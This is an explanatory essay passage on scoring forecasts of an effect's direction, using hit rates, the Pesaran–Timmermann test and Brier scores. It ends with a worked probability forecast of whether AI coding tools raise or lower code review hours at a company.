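In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) came closer to testing direction. They collected 104 papers with forecasts and checked how often forecasters picked the better of two policies. Some ways of combining the forecasts beat random guessing. But the paper also describes an experiment in which economists got the direction wrong. In that experiment, researchers handed in "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money and counted how many people returned them to the owner.

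| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Actual return rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 39% |
| About $13 | 69% | 57% |
| About $94 | 66% | 66% |

Forecasters can predict the level of something accurately and still be wrong about how it responds to a change. The economists predicted the return rate for the wallets with the most money exactly, but they expected more money to make people slightly less honest, and it made them much more honest.

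AI systems may now be better at this. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, 75% to 83% of the results fell inside the range meant to contain 80%.

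Nearly all of those studies were randomized trials with outcomes that researchers could measure soon afterward. The same accuracy may not carry over to forecasts of AI's effect on national energy use, where the response is slower and there is no control group. The main results of all this research are also about the size of errors or the ranking of policies, so they don't show how often experts or AI systems would correctly predict the direction of AI's indirect effects.

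### Scoring a forecast of direction

The hit rate, or share of correct directions, is easy to understand but can mislead, because a forecaster can score well by always predicting the more common direction. Relatively few of the effects in Vivalt's sample were negative after she coded improvements as positive, so always predicting an improvement would get most directions right. Forecasts that AI companies' electricity use, token counts or submissions to a journal will be higher next year would also score well, because these usually rise.

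Suppose that, of 100 quantities, 80 rise and 20 fall. One forecaster says "up" every time, while another tries to tell which will rise and which will fall.

| | Always says "up" | Says "up" or "down" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the quantity rose | 80 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Correct when the quantity fell | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 78% |
| Hit rate expected by chance | 80% | 64% |

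The forecaster who always predicts an increase has the higher hit rate but no skill. The other forecaster predicts decreases too often, but her forecasts are informative because quantities fell in 46% of the cases where she predicted a decrease and in only 11% of those where she predicted an increase.

The last row of the table gives the hit rate each forecaster would get by placing the same number of "up" calls at random. For the second forecaster, who said "up" 74 times, it is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 64%. The Pesaran–Timmermann test (1992) divides the gap between the actual hit rate and this figure by the gap's standard error. Her result is about 3.9, far above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. For someone who always says "up", both the gap and the standard error are zero, so the test gives no result.

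The test treats the outcomes as independent. Ten forecasts about the electricity use of ten AI companies may all depend on the same chip shortage, in which case the evidence they provide is closer to that of one independent forecast than to that of ten.

Forecasters who give probabilities can use the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the quantity rose and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Saying "up" with complete certainty in all 100 cases scores 0.20, and giving an 80% chance every time scores 0.16. If the second forecaster had said 89% for her "up" calls and 54% for her "down" calls, she would have scored 0.136. (Those percentages come from the same 100 cases, so she would probably do a little worse on new ones.) A forecaster shows skill by beating the 0.16 that anyone could get from the base rate, rather than by beating a coin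 toss, which scores 0.25.

The study used to score a forecast can also get the direction wrong. Suppose AI actually raises a workload by 2%, and a study estimates the effect with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The study would show a decrease about a third of the time. Even among statistically significant results, about 13% would have the wrong sign, which Gelman and Carlin call a Type S error. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* treats the probability of getting an effect's direction right as a measure of research quality. A forecaster could check that probability before agreeing to use a study to score a forecast.

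It therefore makes sense to agree in advance on a band of results that count as no change. Tam and colleagues used 2% in either direction. A wider band suits noisy data, but one that is too wide leaves few forecasts to score.

### A worked forecast of code review hours

Imagine a mid-sized software company that hasn't yet adopted AI coding tools. In January 2027 it gives them to a random half of its teams, and the other half waits a year. Will the tools raise or lower the hours that people spend reviewing code? Before making a forecast, someone has to fix five things:

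| What to fix | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Hours people spend reviewing their colleagues' changes |
| Boundary | All human review within the company's teams, but not programmers checking their own AI-written code |
| Date | July to December 2027 |
| Counterfactual | Hours in the teams without the tools, in the same months |
| No-change band | A difference of 5% or less in either direction |

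Choosing the teams at random matters most, because the company can then observe a counterfactual in the teams that were not chosen. Teams should review only their own code, so that the chosen teams do not affect the other teams' results.

A signed diagram doesn't determine whether total review hours will rise or fall. The tools lead to more changes, which adds hours, but they also provide automated review, which lets people skip reviewing some changes. The time per review could rise or fall, since reviewers get help with reading but the changes may be longer.

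The next step is to estimate a range for each of the three factors. The ranges below are judgments, based partly on the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. There, AI raised output per developer by a factor of between 1.46 and 2.09, and the share of changes that people reviewed fell to about three-quarters of its old level. The lower limit for changes is below 1.46 because that company had ordered its developers to double their output. Nobody there recorded how long reviews took, so the last range is mostly a guess.

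| Factor, relative to teams without AI | 90% range | Middle value | Standard deviation of the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of changes | 1.2 to 2.1 | 1.59 | 0.17 |
| Share that a person reviews | 0.65 to 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Time per review | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Total hours | 0.66 to 1.78 | 1.09 | 0.30 |

The log of the total has a mean of about 0.08, so the probability of any increase is 61%. With the 5% band, there is a 54% chance of an increase, a 13% chance of no change and a 33% chance of a decrease.

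Forecasters can adjust these numbers using early data from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found that open-source maintainers handled more changes, with more comments on each, after they began working with an AI reviewer. Suppose that, compared with the case where AI lowers review hours, such a finding is 1.5 times as likely if AI raises them and 1.25 times as likely if it makes no difference. Multiplying each probability by its factor and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 63%, 12% and 25%. A bigger adjustment would be hard to justify, because adoption in that study wasn't random and volunteers differ from employees.

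Past cases add little here, so the forecast stays at 63%. AI cut the work of reading breast scans by 44%, but the number of scans was fixed, whereas programmers can write as many changes as they like. Submissions to arXiv can also increase, but their number doesn't measure how many hours its moderators work. Averaging separate forecasts from several people who know the company would probably improve the forecast.

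The company can score a forecast with three outcomes by adding up the squared errors for all three. This forecast would score 0.21 after an increase and 0.97 after a decrease, while a forecast that gave each outcome a one-third probability would score 0.67 whatever happened. One result can't show whether the forecaster has any skill, so other companies would have to run the same comparison.

The company could also improve the forecast by measuring one of the factors in a short pilot. Before the adjustment for early data, the forecast chance of any increase was 61%. The table shows how that chance would change if the measured value were one standard deviation below or above the middle of the range.

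| Factor measured | Low result | Chance of an increase | High result | Chance of an increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per review | 0.69 | 28% | 1.05 | 91% |
| Number of changes | 1.34 | 36% | 1.88 | 85% |
| Share that a person reviews | 0.71 | 43% | 0.92 | 78% |

Time per review is the measurement most likely to change the predicted direction. With the other two factors at their middle values, the forecast switches to a decrease if reviewers with AI spend less than about 78% as long on each change as reviewers without it. Companies also seem least likely to have this measurement, because timing reviews requires a record of when people are reading, while changes are easy to count.
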